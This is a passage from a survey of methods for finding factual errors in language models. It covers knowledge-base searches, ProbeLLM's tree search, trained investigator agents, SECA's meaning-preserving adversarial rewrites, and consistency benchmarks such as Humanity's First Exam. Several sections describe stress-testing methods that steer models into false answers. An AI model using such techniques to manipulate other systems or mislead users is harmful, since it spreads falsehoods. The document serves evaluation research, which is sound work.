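If models fail on the same facts, a tester can search for errors in a cheap model and then try them on an expensive one. Song and colleagues compared the errors SEA had discovered and found that failures were correlated across model families. Even so, many errors can occur in only one model, and Simhi and colleagues found little overlap between models' errors on facts that both models had learned.

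Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, measured how much models overlap in the facts they don't know. They asked each of five open models about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. A fact counted as unknown to a model if fewer than a quarter of the model's answers were right. They tested every fact instead of searching for errors, and the facts were obscure enough that each model did not know 67–93% of them, depending on the language.

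When one model did not know a fact, a model from a different family did not know it either in 76–99% of cases. Most of that agreement comes from how little the models knew. If a model does not know 80% of the facts, predicting that it knows none of them is right 80% of the time. Predictions based on another model's list of unknown facts were only 4 to 22 percentage points more accurate than this kind of baseline.

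Model size also affects which errors a search finds. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 missed 98% of the facts that the 31-billion-parameter version missed. But the larger version got nearly twice as many of the facts right, so a tester who searches a small model to save money will collect many errors that the large model does not make.

A model that lacks a fact doesn't always give a false answer, either. Llama 3.1, an older model from Meta, answered "I don't know" or something similar for 52% of the facts it lacked when asked in Arabic, but for only 5% when asked in English. A tester asking about those facts would therefore get mostly false answers in English and about half as many in Arabic.

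The results of Aijaz and colleagues and of Simhi and colleagues are consistent if models share gaps in their training text but differ in which known facts they fail to recall. One model's errors would then be good candidates for testing another model when the facts are rare, but poor ones when the first model failed to recall a known fact. The tester still has to put each question to the target model. For rare facts this takes few queries, since Aijaz and colleagues found that a single wrong answer correctly identified an unknown fact 91–97% of the time.

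### How much of this applies to current models

An error rate of 38% cannot be used to estimate what SEA would find in a leading model today. The models that Song and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025. The newest models in HalluHunter's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, came out in spring 2025. Aijaz and colleagues used models from 2026, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, but did not test a search method. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a tree search over generated questions and compares it with two other methods, but not with SEA.

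Higher accuracy also makes it harder to start the search, a problem these experiments barely tested. SEA and HalluHunter use the errors they have already found to choose where to search next, and their first random batches contained plenty. The model in the first section, with 500 errors in a million questions, would give them far fewer. A random batch of 1,000 questions has only a 33% chance of containing at least one of the model's 400 errors about railway stations. Without that first error, nothing would direct the search toward stations.

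Once the search has found the error, the guidance becomes very valuable, because the model fails on questions about stations 400 times as often as on questions overall. The tester of a highly accurate model should therefore not choose the first batch at random. It could consist of rarely mentioned facts, or of errors that a search has already found in another model.

### What lies outside the search

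These searches can find an error only if the knowledge base contains the correct fact. SEA can test only what is in Wikipedia's paragraphs, and HalluHunter only what Wikidata can express as a chain of relations. HalluHunter's open questions must also have a single listed answer. Neither method can test the dosage in an unpublished hospital protocol, although models may well do worse on such facts than on Wikipedia's. A company can replace Wikipedia with its own documents, and it should if its users mostly ask about those.

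*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2025) starts with the model's statements instead of a knowledge base. The researchers extracted 101 million triplets about more than 2.9 million subjects from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and then analysed them. This can reveal false statements on subjects that no tester thought to include, but showing that they are false still requires a reliable source, such as a knowledge base.

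SEA and HalluHunter also miss errors that depend on wording. They ask a plain question about a true fact and move to a different fact when the model answers correctly, even if it would answer wrongly after a small change of phrasing. Multiple-choice questions hide further failures of recall.

The error rate at the end of a search applies only to the region searched, and it depends on when the search stopped. In HalluHunter's tests, the nine models were wrong on 39% of random questions, 52% of questions in the first adaptive round and 63% in the fifth. The 39% is the closest of the three to an error rate for the whole knowledge base, but it is not an error rate for the questions people ask.

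## Using a language model to write test questions guided by earlier failures

Questions drawn from a knowledge base can only cover facts that someone has recorded, while a second language model, the generator, can write questions about anything, including the comparisons, exceptions and practical advice that databases leave out. But the tester then has no ready-made reference answers, and the generator may waste queries on questions that are repetitive, odd or impossible to answer.

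### An early attempt on GPT-3

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) searched for false statements in the output of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They started without a way to recognise false statements, because a team that already had a reliable detector could simply use it to filter the model's output.

In the Explore stage, they collected sentences from GPT-3 with prompts such as "A weird fact:". They removed those that did not look like factual claims, grouped the rest by similarity and sampled evenly from the groups, so that common subjects would not crowd out unusual ones.

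In the Establish stage, contractors labelled 20,000 of these statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. In the resulting dataset, CommonClaim, 60% of the statements are labelled true, 22% false and 18% neither. Two people labelled each statement, agreeing on 60.5% and contradicting each other outright on 11.7%. Casper and colleagues then trained five classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to imitate the labels.

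The Exploit stage used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. A small model wrote prompts for GPT-3 to continue. It earned a reward when the classifiers labeled the continuation false, plus a bonus when the prompts in a batch differed from one another. Without the bonus, the small model wrote the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples.

The classifiers judged 30% of the Explore statements false, compared with 74% of the continuations that the trained generator elicited. But almost all of the generator's prompts were fragments about US politics, such as "Republicans are accusing Democrats of using fears that Russians plan", which do not resemble questions a user would ask. Many of the continuations were gibberish.

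The 74% is also weak evidence of falsehood, because it comes from the classifiers that supplied the reward. On held-out statements, they correctly identified only 44% of the false ones. CommonClaim contained very little about politics, which Casper and colleagues take as a sign that the classifiers had learned something general about falsehood. It could equally mean that the generator had found a subject the classifiers handled badly. That did happen in a control experiment with classifiers trained on CREAK, an existing set of true and false claims. They classified 95% of the elicited continuations as false, but the text was mostly toxic or violent and made no factual claim.

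A search for factual errors that relies on common-knowledge labels will also miss popular myths. For example, contractors marked the statement that camels store water in their humps as true, because most people believe it.

### How ProbeLLM chooses the next question

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, ICML 2026) approaches both problems differently. It does not train the generator, and it uses only questions with a definite answer. The generator can search the web and run Python code to write each question and establish the reference answer. A judge model then compares the target model's response with that answer.

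The search starts from benchmark questions that the target model already got wrong, and it can extend them in two ways. Micro, the local regime, changes a detail but stays on the subject. If the target model had answered that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, Micro might generate a question about whether the Suez Canal is. Macro, the broad regime, looks for new subjects. It groups the questions generated so far, takes the most typical question from each group, and prompts the generator to write about a subject that none of them cover.

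ProbeLLM keeps the questions in a tree for each regime, with every new question attached to the one it came from. Each question, or node, has two counters. N is the number of times the search has passed through the node to try a new question, and E is the number of those new questions that the target model got wrong. To decide where to go next, the search gives each child v of the current node u a score,

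score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v)),

and follows the child with the highest score. It chooses between Macro and Micro in the same way.

The first term is the failure rate below that child so far, and the second is large for children with few visits. The weight β sets the balance between exploiting what the search has already found, which the first term favours, and exploring, which the second favours. Suppose the parent has 20 visits, child A has produced 4 failures in 10 visits, and child B has produced none in 2.

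| Exploration weight | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0.40 + 0.27 = 0.67 | 0 + 0.61 = 0.61 | A |
| β = 1 | 0.40 + 0.55 = 0.95 | 0 + 1.22 = 1.22 | B |

The choice switches from A to B at a weight of about 0.59. Even with a weight of 0.5, the search eventually returns to B. For example, if the next two questions under A produce no failures, A's score falls to 0.59 while B's rises to 0.62, and the search visits B a third time. Two questions are too few to rule out B, since a child with a true failure rate of 40% would produce no failures in two visits 36% of the time.

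Huang and colleagues cite a proof that a rule of this kind eventually concentrates on the most productive branch. Their version limits the expected number of visits to a worse branch to

8 ln n / Δ² + 1 + π²/3,

where n is the total number of visits and Δ is the gap between the two branches' failure rates. They gave each run 100 questions. With n = 100 and a gap of 30 percentage points, the limit is about 414 visits, so it guarantees nothing at that budget. Whether the rule works well over 100 questions is a matter for experiment.

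If no child has produced a failure, every first term is zero and the search picks the child with the fewest visits. Like SEA and HalluHunter, ProbeLLM therefore must find some errors before its rule can guide the search.

After a model fails a question, a tester can estimate how many local variants of it are worth trying. If each variant independently fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of n variants fails is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten variants give an 89% chance of another failure when p is 20%, but only a 40% chance when p is 5%. Ten correct answers are therefore fairly good evidence that p is below 20%, but poor evidence that it is below 5%.

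### From single failures to failure modes

ProbeLLM groups wrong answers because a list of them is hard to act on. A language model first describes how each answer went wrong, and ProbeLLM then groups the failures by comparing both the questions and these descriptions. Grouping by subject alone would put a misremembered date and a calculation error together if both were about chemistry. ProbeLLM leaves a failure ungrouped if no other is close to it.

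Another model then describes what each group has in common. It receives a few typical failures and some from the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly. For example, a target model might give the wrong opening years for five rebuilt railway stations but the right year for a similar station that was never rebuilt. This comparison suggests that the model gives the date of the current building, while the failures alone would suggest only that it is bad at station dates. The tester can check the description by asking about more rebuilt stations.

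Five annotators tested whether the groups made sense. They saw five failures at a time, four from one group and one from another, and picked out the odd one 93% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. However, for the five target models with published figures, between 32% and 51% of the cases the search found belonged to no group.

### What ProbeLLM found

Huang and colleagues tested 12 target models, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as both generator and judge. They took the starting questions from five benchmarks. TruthfulQA is the most relevant to factuality because its questions invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that veins look blue because they carry deoxygenated blood. MMLU tests both knowledge and reasoning with multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects. The other three cover programming, language comprehension and everyday reasoning. The table shows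 the share of generated questions that seven of the models got wrong.

| Target model | Errors, TruthfulQA start | Errors, MMLU start |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 38% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 40% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 86% |

A separate experiment compared OpenAI models from different years on four of the benchmarks. The average error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, to 29% for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the number of failure modes fell from 16 to 5. The error rate fell least in the TruthfulQA runs, which were the closest to factuality. It dropped from 67% to 41%, which was GPT-5.2's highest error rate on the four benchmarks.

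These percentages depend heavily on which model writes the questions. In the TruthfulQA run, GPT-5.2 got 28% of the questions wrong when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 59% wrong when Llama 3.3 70B, an older and weaker model, did. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works with any generator. Another possible explanation is that the weaker generator wrote more faulty questions or wrong reference answers. Averaged over four benchmarks, replacing Claude with Llama raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rate from 31% to 56%, but raised that of Ministral 8B, the weakest target, only from 55% to 61%. Faulty questions could produce this pattern, because they add more errors for a model that would otherwise have been right more often.

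*ErrEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that machine-written questions frequently contain factual errors or answers that do not match the question, and that automatic evaluators tend to overlook these defects. Web search and code should help. In ProbeLLM's human checks, annotators found 94% of the questions answerable, 96% unambiguous and 94% of the reference answers correct. As with SEA's questions, though, the small share of wrong reference answers (6.4%) could account for a larger share of the apparent errors, up to 22% at a 29% error rate.

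The annotators agreed with the judge model in every case they reviewed, which suggests that its marking was reliable. It is still worth testing whether the same model should both write and judge the tests. *CART* (2026), which applied adaptive testing to safety failures, found that the model that writes the most effective tests is not necessarily the best judge.

### Whether the search itself makes the difference

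Huang and colleagues compared the failure modes ProbeLLM found with those in the original benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the benchmark failures formed 4 groups averaging 60 members, and ProbeLLM's formed 19 groups averaging 13. Each set contains about 240 failures, so the larger number of groups does not simply reflect more errors. When the researchers mixed equal numbers of failures from the two sources, few groups contained both kinds, and they concluded that ProbeLLM had found new weaknesses. But some of the separation may come from style, because the grouping depends partly on the text of each question, and machine-written questions may read differently from benchmark ones.

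Huang and colleagues also compared ProbeLLM with two earlier methods on Llama 3.1 8B. AutoDetect collects low-scoring answers, has a model name the topics they share, and writes harder questions on those topics. PAIR rewrites a single question repeatedly. In the TruthfulQA runs, Llama got 78% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, 56% of AutoDetect's and 40% of PAIR's. The comparison favors ProbeLLM because it starts from questions Llama has already failed, while the other two start from a sample of benchmark questions. PAIR's designers built it to make models break safety rules, and Huang and colleagues treat it as a reference point, not a strict competitor.

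Their further experiments changed parts of the method:

- **Depth:** questions further down the tree had higher error rates for four of the five benchmarks. For the fifth, SuperGLUE, the rate dipped at the fourth level.
- **Tools:** questions written with web search or Python exposed more errors than simple rewordings did.
- **Balance between regimes:** the ratio of Macro to Micro questions showed no consistent relation to the error rate.

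The researchers take the last result as evidence that the search has to adapt the balance to each model, but the result would look the same if the balance hardly mattered. To tell these explanations apart, they would need to replace the selection rule with random choice while keeping the same generator and tools, and they did not report such a run.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) provides evidence that earlier failures help a generator, from a separate experiment on trivia questions. Its method stores questions that the target model got wrong in an archive, with slots for different combinations of topic, length and question word (such as "who" or "when"). A model then modifies the stored questions to fill the remaining slots. A version that wrote every question from scratch found less effective and less varied questions and filled fewer slots. However, the target was a small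 Llama 2 model and a larger Llama 2 model supplied the "correct" answers, so some of the failures may have been the larger model's mistakes.

ProbeLLM is cheap as long as errors are common. In the TruthfulQA runs, a question cost about 8 cents on average under Macro and 5.5 cents under Micro, including the judging and the tools. At 8 cents a question and a 40% error rate, finding an error costs 20 cents. If the target model got only one question in a thousand wrong, finding an error would cost $80 until the search reached questions the model got wrong more often.

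### Training a model to elicit falsehoods

ProbeLLM's generator does not improve at writing questions, because it retains nothing about the target model beyond the instructions for the next question. An investigator model can improve through training. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) trained one to work backwards from an unwanted response to a prompt that produces it.

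The researchers first collected ordinary prompts and the target model's responses, and trained the investigator to guess the prompt from the response. The investigator then wrote several prompts for each unwanted response, and the researchers trained it to prefer those that made the response more likely. With this second step alone, the investigator often came to rely on a single trick. In a related task, where the target model had to produce an exact string of words, some investigators learned to write "repeat after me" followed by the string.

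To get more variety, the researchers repeated the training with a penalty for familiar prompts. In each new round, a prompt x for an unwanted response y earned

log p_target(y | x) − λ log p_earlier(x | y).

The first term is high if the prompt makes the target model likely to give the response. The second term lowers the reward if the investigators from earlier rounds would probably have written the same prompt. A higher λ leads to more exploration, as a higher β does in ProbeLLM.

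In the exact-string task, the extra variety made the average prompt less effective but the best of 25 prompts more effective. A tester who can try only one prompt is therefore better off using the strategy that has worked best so far, while one who can try 25 is better off mixing strategies.

To elicit factual errors, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues used an investigator model to try to make Llama 3.1 8B support each of 3,600 false answers to TruthfulQA questions. It succeeded on 85% of them, counting a success if any of 25 prompts worked. If every prompt had the same independent chance of working, a 7.4% chance per prompt would be enough to reach that rate. Before the reward-based training, when the investigator had only learned to guess prompts from responses, it already succeeded on 82%.

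Two of the published prompts show how much the results vary in quality. One is a question that anyone curious about bullfighting might ask: what visual and auditory cues do matadors use to provoke the bull? The prompt doesn't mention red, but the target model says that the colour of the cape helps to provoke the animal. The other prompt is a first-person account of turning into a vampire after a bite. The target model continues the story and describes an enzyme in the vampire's saliva. The grader counted this as support for the claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires, although a model continuing a horror story is hardly presenting the claim as fact.

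The method requires the target model's probability for a chosen response, which companies often do not reveal for leading models. It also requires a list of falsehoods to elicit, so it can show which innocent questions bring out a known myth, but it will not find a mistake that nobody has thought of.

Highly accurate models are also harder to train an investigator on, because the investigator is almost never rewarded and so learns almost nothing. Transluce, a non-profit research lab where several of the investigator paper's researchers work, has developed a partial remedy. According to a talk published by FAR.AI, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a separate model proposes responses that show the rare behaviour, and these are used to estimate a lower bound on how often the target model would produce it. The bound can rise gradually as prompts improve, even while the behaviour is still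 too rare to observe. According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, Transluce has used this method to train investigators that write realistic prompts for open-weight models such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek. The examples concern odd behaviour in general, so the method's value for finding factual errors has yet to be shown.

### Odd questions and merely difficult ones

Critics of generated tests object that a generator rewarded for causing failures will drift towards questions that no one would ask or that are simply very hard. The political fragments and the vampire story show that the first kind of drift does happen.

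A poorly chosen reward can lead to questions that don't reveal factual errors. In *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, Wang and Lu (2026) trained a questioner to find what small models did and did not know. They rewarded changes in the target model's uncertainty from one answer to the next, without checking whether the answers were right. Their examples of questions beyond the target model's knowledge include "Are there limits to human creativity?" and one about the challenges telemedicine might face in the future. Such questions have many good answers, so a model is uncertain how to word its own. The method would also miss false answers that a model gives confidently.

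Testers can instead make validity part of the reward. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images. It rewards a question only if it is well formed and answerable, differs from earlier failures, and gets a wrong answer, and it penalizes invalid questions. Other testers rely on instructions. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gives a model an earlier reasoning error and asks for five new questions that provoke the same mistake, can be answered from a supplied text, and do not sound artificial. An instruction is easier to add than a reward, but the tester still has to check that the generator followed it.

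Model-written questions are not necessarily extreme. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), experts inspected questions that a model wrote from chapters of source material after being told to make them hard. The questions ranged from easy to hard, and the experts found none unreasonably difficult and no near-duplicates within the chapters they checked in full. So the drift probably comes more from repeatedly selecting failures than from using a model to write the questions.

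ProbeLLM selects for failures, and its results move towards specialist subjects. One of GPT-5.2's failure modes concerned hyperfine splitting in electron paramagnetic resonance spectroscopy, a laboratory technique for studying unpaired electrons. Huang and colleagues interpret this as progress, with weaknesses becoming confined to narrow fields as models improve. That is plausible, given how far the error rate fell, but a generator told to avoid familiar subjects would also produce questions in narrow fields. The published human ratings cannot show which explanation is right, because they cover whether questions were answerable, clear and correctly marked, not whether anyone would want to ask them.

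A hard question can still expose a genuine error, and a chemist who relies on the model will want to know about its errors in spectroscopy. Difficulty becomes a problem when a tester presents such errors as typical. Comparing the model with people helps to distinguish its particular weaknesses from questions that are hard for everyone. A question that most people answer correctly but the model gets wrong is more informative about the model than one that both get wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering quiz questions together, deliberately uses questions on which one group is stronger than the other.

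Testers can also make test questions more realistic by basing the starting questions on what users ask, as Cheng and colleagues did. ProbeLLM accepts any prompts as a starting point, so a pharmacy could begin with questions its customers have asked and rely mainly on the Micro regime, which stays close to them. The pharmacy would probably find fewer errors for the same money than with an unrestricted search, and would still need a pharmacist to judge which variants a customer might plausibly ask.

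## Rewording and repeating questions the model can answer

The searches in the last two sections need some known errors to guide them. A tester can also start from questions that the target model answers correctly, and reword or repeat them without changing the fact being tested. This suits a highly accurate model because there are many such questions, and each reworded version keeps the original's reference answer. The experiment by Simhi and colleagues shows that this can work, since a new prompt made models give wrong answers about facts they had just stated correctly.

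Asking again can also expose an error before the tester looks anything up. If a question has only one right answer and the model gives two different answers, at least one is false.

### How SECA finds a wording that fails

*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, NeurIPS, 2025) automates the search for such wordings. It looks for "semantically equivalent and coherent attacks", which are rewrites that keep a question's meaning and read like normal language. In one example, the target model correctly solved 24 = 2p, choosing 12 from the options 4, 8, 12 and 24. When asked instead what p is if doubling it results in 24, the model chose 8 and justified it with a nonsensical calculation.

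Other ways to provoke false answers include adding nonsense characters, telling the model to answer falsely, and changing the question, for instance to 24 = 3p. Liang and colleagues exclude these because they reveal little about the errors an ordinary user would meet. They also object to the trained investigator described in the previous section because its prompts often depart from the original question.

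SECA looks for the rewrite x of an original question x₀ that maximises

log P(y* | x), provided that x means the same as x₀,

where P is the target model's probability of giving the answer y*, and y* is the wrong option that the model considers most likely. The search starts with three copies of the original question and repeats four steps:

1. A proposer, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 Nano, writes three new versions of each current version. Its instructions vary at random, asking for a "creative" rewording one time and a "refined" paraphrase the next, so that it does not keep producing the same sentence.
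2. The program measures how likely the target model is to choose the wrong option under each new version, and discards any that do no better than the best version so far.
3. A checker, the stronger GPT-4.1 Mini, compares the remaining versions with the original. It rejects a version if either question does not imply the other, if the rewrite adds or omits information, or if the meaning or the correct answer has changed.
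4. The program keeps the three versions most likely to draw the wrong answer and starts the next round with them.

The search runs for at most 30 rounds and tries up to 270 rewrites of one question in about two minutes. Measuring the probabilities before checking meaning saves money because the more expensive model processes only the promising rewrites.

### What SECA found

The researchers began with 347 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, covering 16 subjects. They chose questions for which every target model assigned the highest probability to the correct option. The targets were five open models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, plus GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Nano. They also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on the first 30% of the questions.

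An attack succeeded if the target model chose a wrong option and then gave an explanation that another model, GPT-4.1, judged to be false or to misrepresent the question. The table shows the published success rates for four of the target models, averaged over the 16 subjects. A try is one answer to a given prompt. The models sometimes fail on the original questions too, because they choose their answers with some randomness.

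| Target model | Original question, one try | Original question, within 30 tries | SECA rewrite, one try | SECA rewrite, within 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 56% | 29% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.6% | 5% | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 6% | 29% | 34% |

In a separate comparison on 218 questions, SECA raised the success rate within 30 tries from 48% to 80% for Llama 3.2 3B, and from 10% to 37% for Qwen 2.5 7B. An older method that adds nonsense characters reached 6% and 0.6%, which is worse than leaving the questions unchanged.

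Liang and colleagues found that rewording was less effective in some subjects that rely on retrieving knowledge, such as law and philosophy, than in subjects that require reasoning. For GPT-4o-mini, the success rate within 30 tries was 7% in international law and 46% in mathematics. This suggests that many of the errors were slips in reasoning rather than failures to recall a fact, although the rate was also 46% in clinical knowledge.

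SECA's prompts were also longer than the originals and used more varied words, and the researchers concluded that such wording makes false answers more likely. But the proposer was told to be "expressive" and "linguistically rich", so its rewrites would probably have been longer even if length had no effect. Comparing the successful rewrites with the discarded ones would be a better test.

### Whether the rewrites kept their meaning

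The paper reports an equivalence error of 0.00, meaning that none of SECA's final prompts changed the meaning of the question. But this result was almost guaranteed, because the same checker had decided which rewrites to keep.

Two people also judged a sample of rewrites. The published agreement statistics imply a sample of 52 pairs of questions, of which the checker had accepted 31. One annotator thought that 7 of those 31 rewrites (23%) had changed the meaning, and the other thought that 10 (32%) had. The share could be higher among successful attacks, because a rewrite that changes the meaning is more likely to change the answer, and SECA favours rewrites that change the answer.

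One published series of rewrites starts by asking for the wild progenitor of maize. Later versions drop "wild" and ask about an "ancient" or "historical" plant. The answer options stay the same, so such a small change may not affect which one is correct, and some of the non-equivalent rewrites probably still exposed real errors. A tester would have to read each successful rewrite to find out which ones did.

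### Why success within 30 tries exceeds a user's error rate

A search succeeds within 30 tries if at least one of the 30 answers is wrong in the required way. If the answers are independent, an error rate of 1% per answer gives a 26% chance of success, and 5% gives 79%. A user normally reads only one answer, so the search's success rate overstates the user's risk of getting a wrong one.

The one-try rate for SECA's rewrites also overstates the error rate in ordinary use, because a user doesn't try up to 270 wordings of a question and pick the worst. The closest figure in the table to ordinary use is the rate for one try at the original question, which is 0.1% for GPT-4o-mini. But that rate covers only questions that all the models tended to get right.

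The two SECA columns also show that the errors were concentrated in a minority of the rewrites. GPT-4o-mini failed on 18% of single tries. If every rewrite had been equally likely to fail, 30 tries would have exposed an error on 99.7% of the questions, but they did so on only 28%. The rewrites that failed at all did so about two times in three, so a tester who has found such a wording can easily reproduce the error.

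SECA can be used only on models whose probability for each answer option is available. The researchers did not try it on models that reason before they answer, where it is harder to predict where the answer will appear. A follow-up, *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), adapts the method to open-ended answers. One version needs no probabilities, because a judge model scores each answer for hallucination and the search keeps the rewrite with the highest score. But the adapted method targets answers that conflict with the prompt, so it is not mainly a test of factual knowledge.

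### At least one right answer, or all of them

If a model attempts a task k times, pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all of them are. Pass@k suits tasks where someone can recognise a good answer and discard the rest, such as writing a program that must pass a test. Someone looking up a drug dose usually cannot tell which answer is right, so pass^k is more relevant to factual questions.

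If each attempt is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

For a model with 99% accuracy per attempt, the chance of four correct answers in a row is 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, and the chance of sixteen is 0.99¹⁶, or 85.1%. Its pass@4, the chance that at least one of four answers is correct, is 99.999999%. The same model can therefore look almost perfect or noticeably unreliable, depending on the measure.

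Some questions are much harder for a model than others, so real errors are not independent in this way. Suppose a model always answers 99 questions correctly and always gets the hundredth wrong. Its accuracy per attempt is 99%, and its average pass^16 is also 99%, since repeating a question never changes the result. If repeated answers to the same question are independent, a model with 99% accuracy has an average pass^16 of at least 85.1%. It averages exactly 85.1% only if it is equally likely to get each question wrong.

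### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) measured consistency on tasks that most people find easy. Its benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family contains an original prompt, called the seed, and three variants that require the same skill.

A variant can have a different correct answer from its seed, so the variants are not paraphrases like SECA's. In one family, the seed is a question about the colour of the second letter of every word in a sentence shown in coloured letters. One variant is about the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and another is about all the vowels in a phrase.

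To choose the skills, the researchers started from widely shared social-media posts about models making silly mistakes. They then wrote new seeds, keeping only those that passed three tests:

- The seed had to isolate a single skill.
- At least one of five models from spring 2026 had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts.
- Reviewers had to agree that the task was easy to explain, that people could do it without expertise, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

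Each variant also had to make at least one model fail, this time out of seven. Four people then tried every seed without tools, and the researchers kept a family only if at least three of them solved its seed. A further audit removed 115 of the remaining 251 families, for reasons such as ambiguous prompts, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task. Because the researchers selected prompts that models had failed, the scores do not show how often models fail on everyday questions.

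Each of the 18 models in the main comparison answered every prompt six times. If c of the six answers were correct, the estimate of pass^4 for that prompt is the share of all possible sets of four answers that contain no error:

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The family score, which the paper calls family pass^4, multiplies this figure over the four prompts:

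family pass^4 = ∏ C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4), for j = 1 to 4.

The score estimates the chance that all 16 answers are correct when the model answers each of the four prompts four times. A single error can lower it sharply. If a model answers each prompt six times and makes one error in the 24 answers, its score for that family is 5/15, or 33%. The final figure is the average over the 136 families.

The five best models were right on 96–98% of single attempts, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. People working without tools got 90.8% of the final seeds right on one attempt, so the models did at least as well as people at these tasks overall. The researchers did not measure how consistent people are over repeated attempts and variants.

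The table gives the results for the five models. The last column shows what each family score would be if all 16 answers were independent and equally likely to be right.

| Model | One attempt | Same prompt, four in a row | Family score | Family score if answers were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
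| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |

### Whether to repeat a prompt or change it

GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly on 97.8% of single attempts and got 97.5% of prompts right four times in a row, so repeating a prompt revealed almost nothing new. Nearly all its errors came from roughly 11 of the 544 prompts, which it failed every time or almost every time. With a model like this, a tester who has a limited number of queries should use them on different prompts.

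Repetition is more useful when the model does little reasoning before it answers. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 94.9% of single attempts but answered only 90.7% of prompts correctly four times in a row, and its family score fell to 74.3%. Its pass@4 was 97.9% at both settings, so more reasoning mostly removed errors that appeared in only some of the four attempts. A company that runs a model with little reasoning should repeat its test questions more often.

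Changing a prompt slightly can expose an error that repeating it would miss. Among the 12 best models, in 61–85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one prompt and got the other three right all six times. A tester who tried one randomly chosen prompt from such a family would have a 75% chance of missing the problem.

A model's failure on one prompt was a weak predictor of failure on the other prompts in its family. For the 12 best models, family scores were only 2–8 percentage points higher than they would have been if failures on the four prompts were unrelated. This weakens the case for searching near each error found, as ProbeLLM's Micro regime does. But selecting only variants that caused some model to fail may have weakened the link between failures, and most of the tasks are not about facts. Errors that come from a missing source should still cluster around the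 facts in that source.

Different models often failed the same prompt. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models answered that variant wrong 78 times out of 108, and the other three prompts 11 times in total. This supports testing a model on prompts that another model failed, even though Simhi and colleagues found little overlap between models' errors on known facts.

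### How far this applies to facts

Humanity's First Exam provides little evidence about models' factual knowledge. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging the direction of an arrow, and 316 of the 544 prompts include an image. Only 12 prompts are in the category closest to factual knowledge, which tests whether a model notices that something never happened or does not exist. Kelly and colleagues also gave the models no search tools, so the results do not show how well models look facts up.

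The family score also counts refusals, answers cut off by the length limit and technical errors as failures, although they are not false statements. Counting them as correct would raise Claude Fable 5.2's score from 73.7% to 76.9%. Only Anthropic's models refused any questions.

Errors on factual questions may vary more between attempts. When Kalai and colleagues made Gemini 3 Pro abstain if its two answers to a question differed, about two thirds of its wrong answers disappeared. This makes sense if the model was guessing, because a second guess at an unknown date can easily differ from the first. The method missed the other third, since a model can also repeat a false answer.

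Repeating a question works best when the model sometimes gets it right. If a model answers a question wrongly 20% of the time, four independent attempts have a 59% chance of including both right and wrong answers. If it is wrong 99% of the time, the chance is only 4%. A tester without reference answers would therefore miss most of the errors a model makes consistently, including many popular myths.

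### Different answers on different days

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a test of how consistently chatbots answer questions that matter to the public. Fact checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The test covered five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*.

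Full Fact scored the answers on factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance and not spreading misinformation. Consistency meant giving materially the same answer over time and when the question was reworded. For the first report, the team checked by hand repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple factual queries to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

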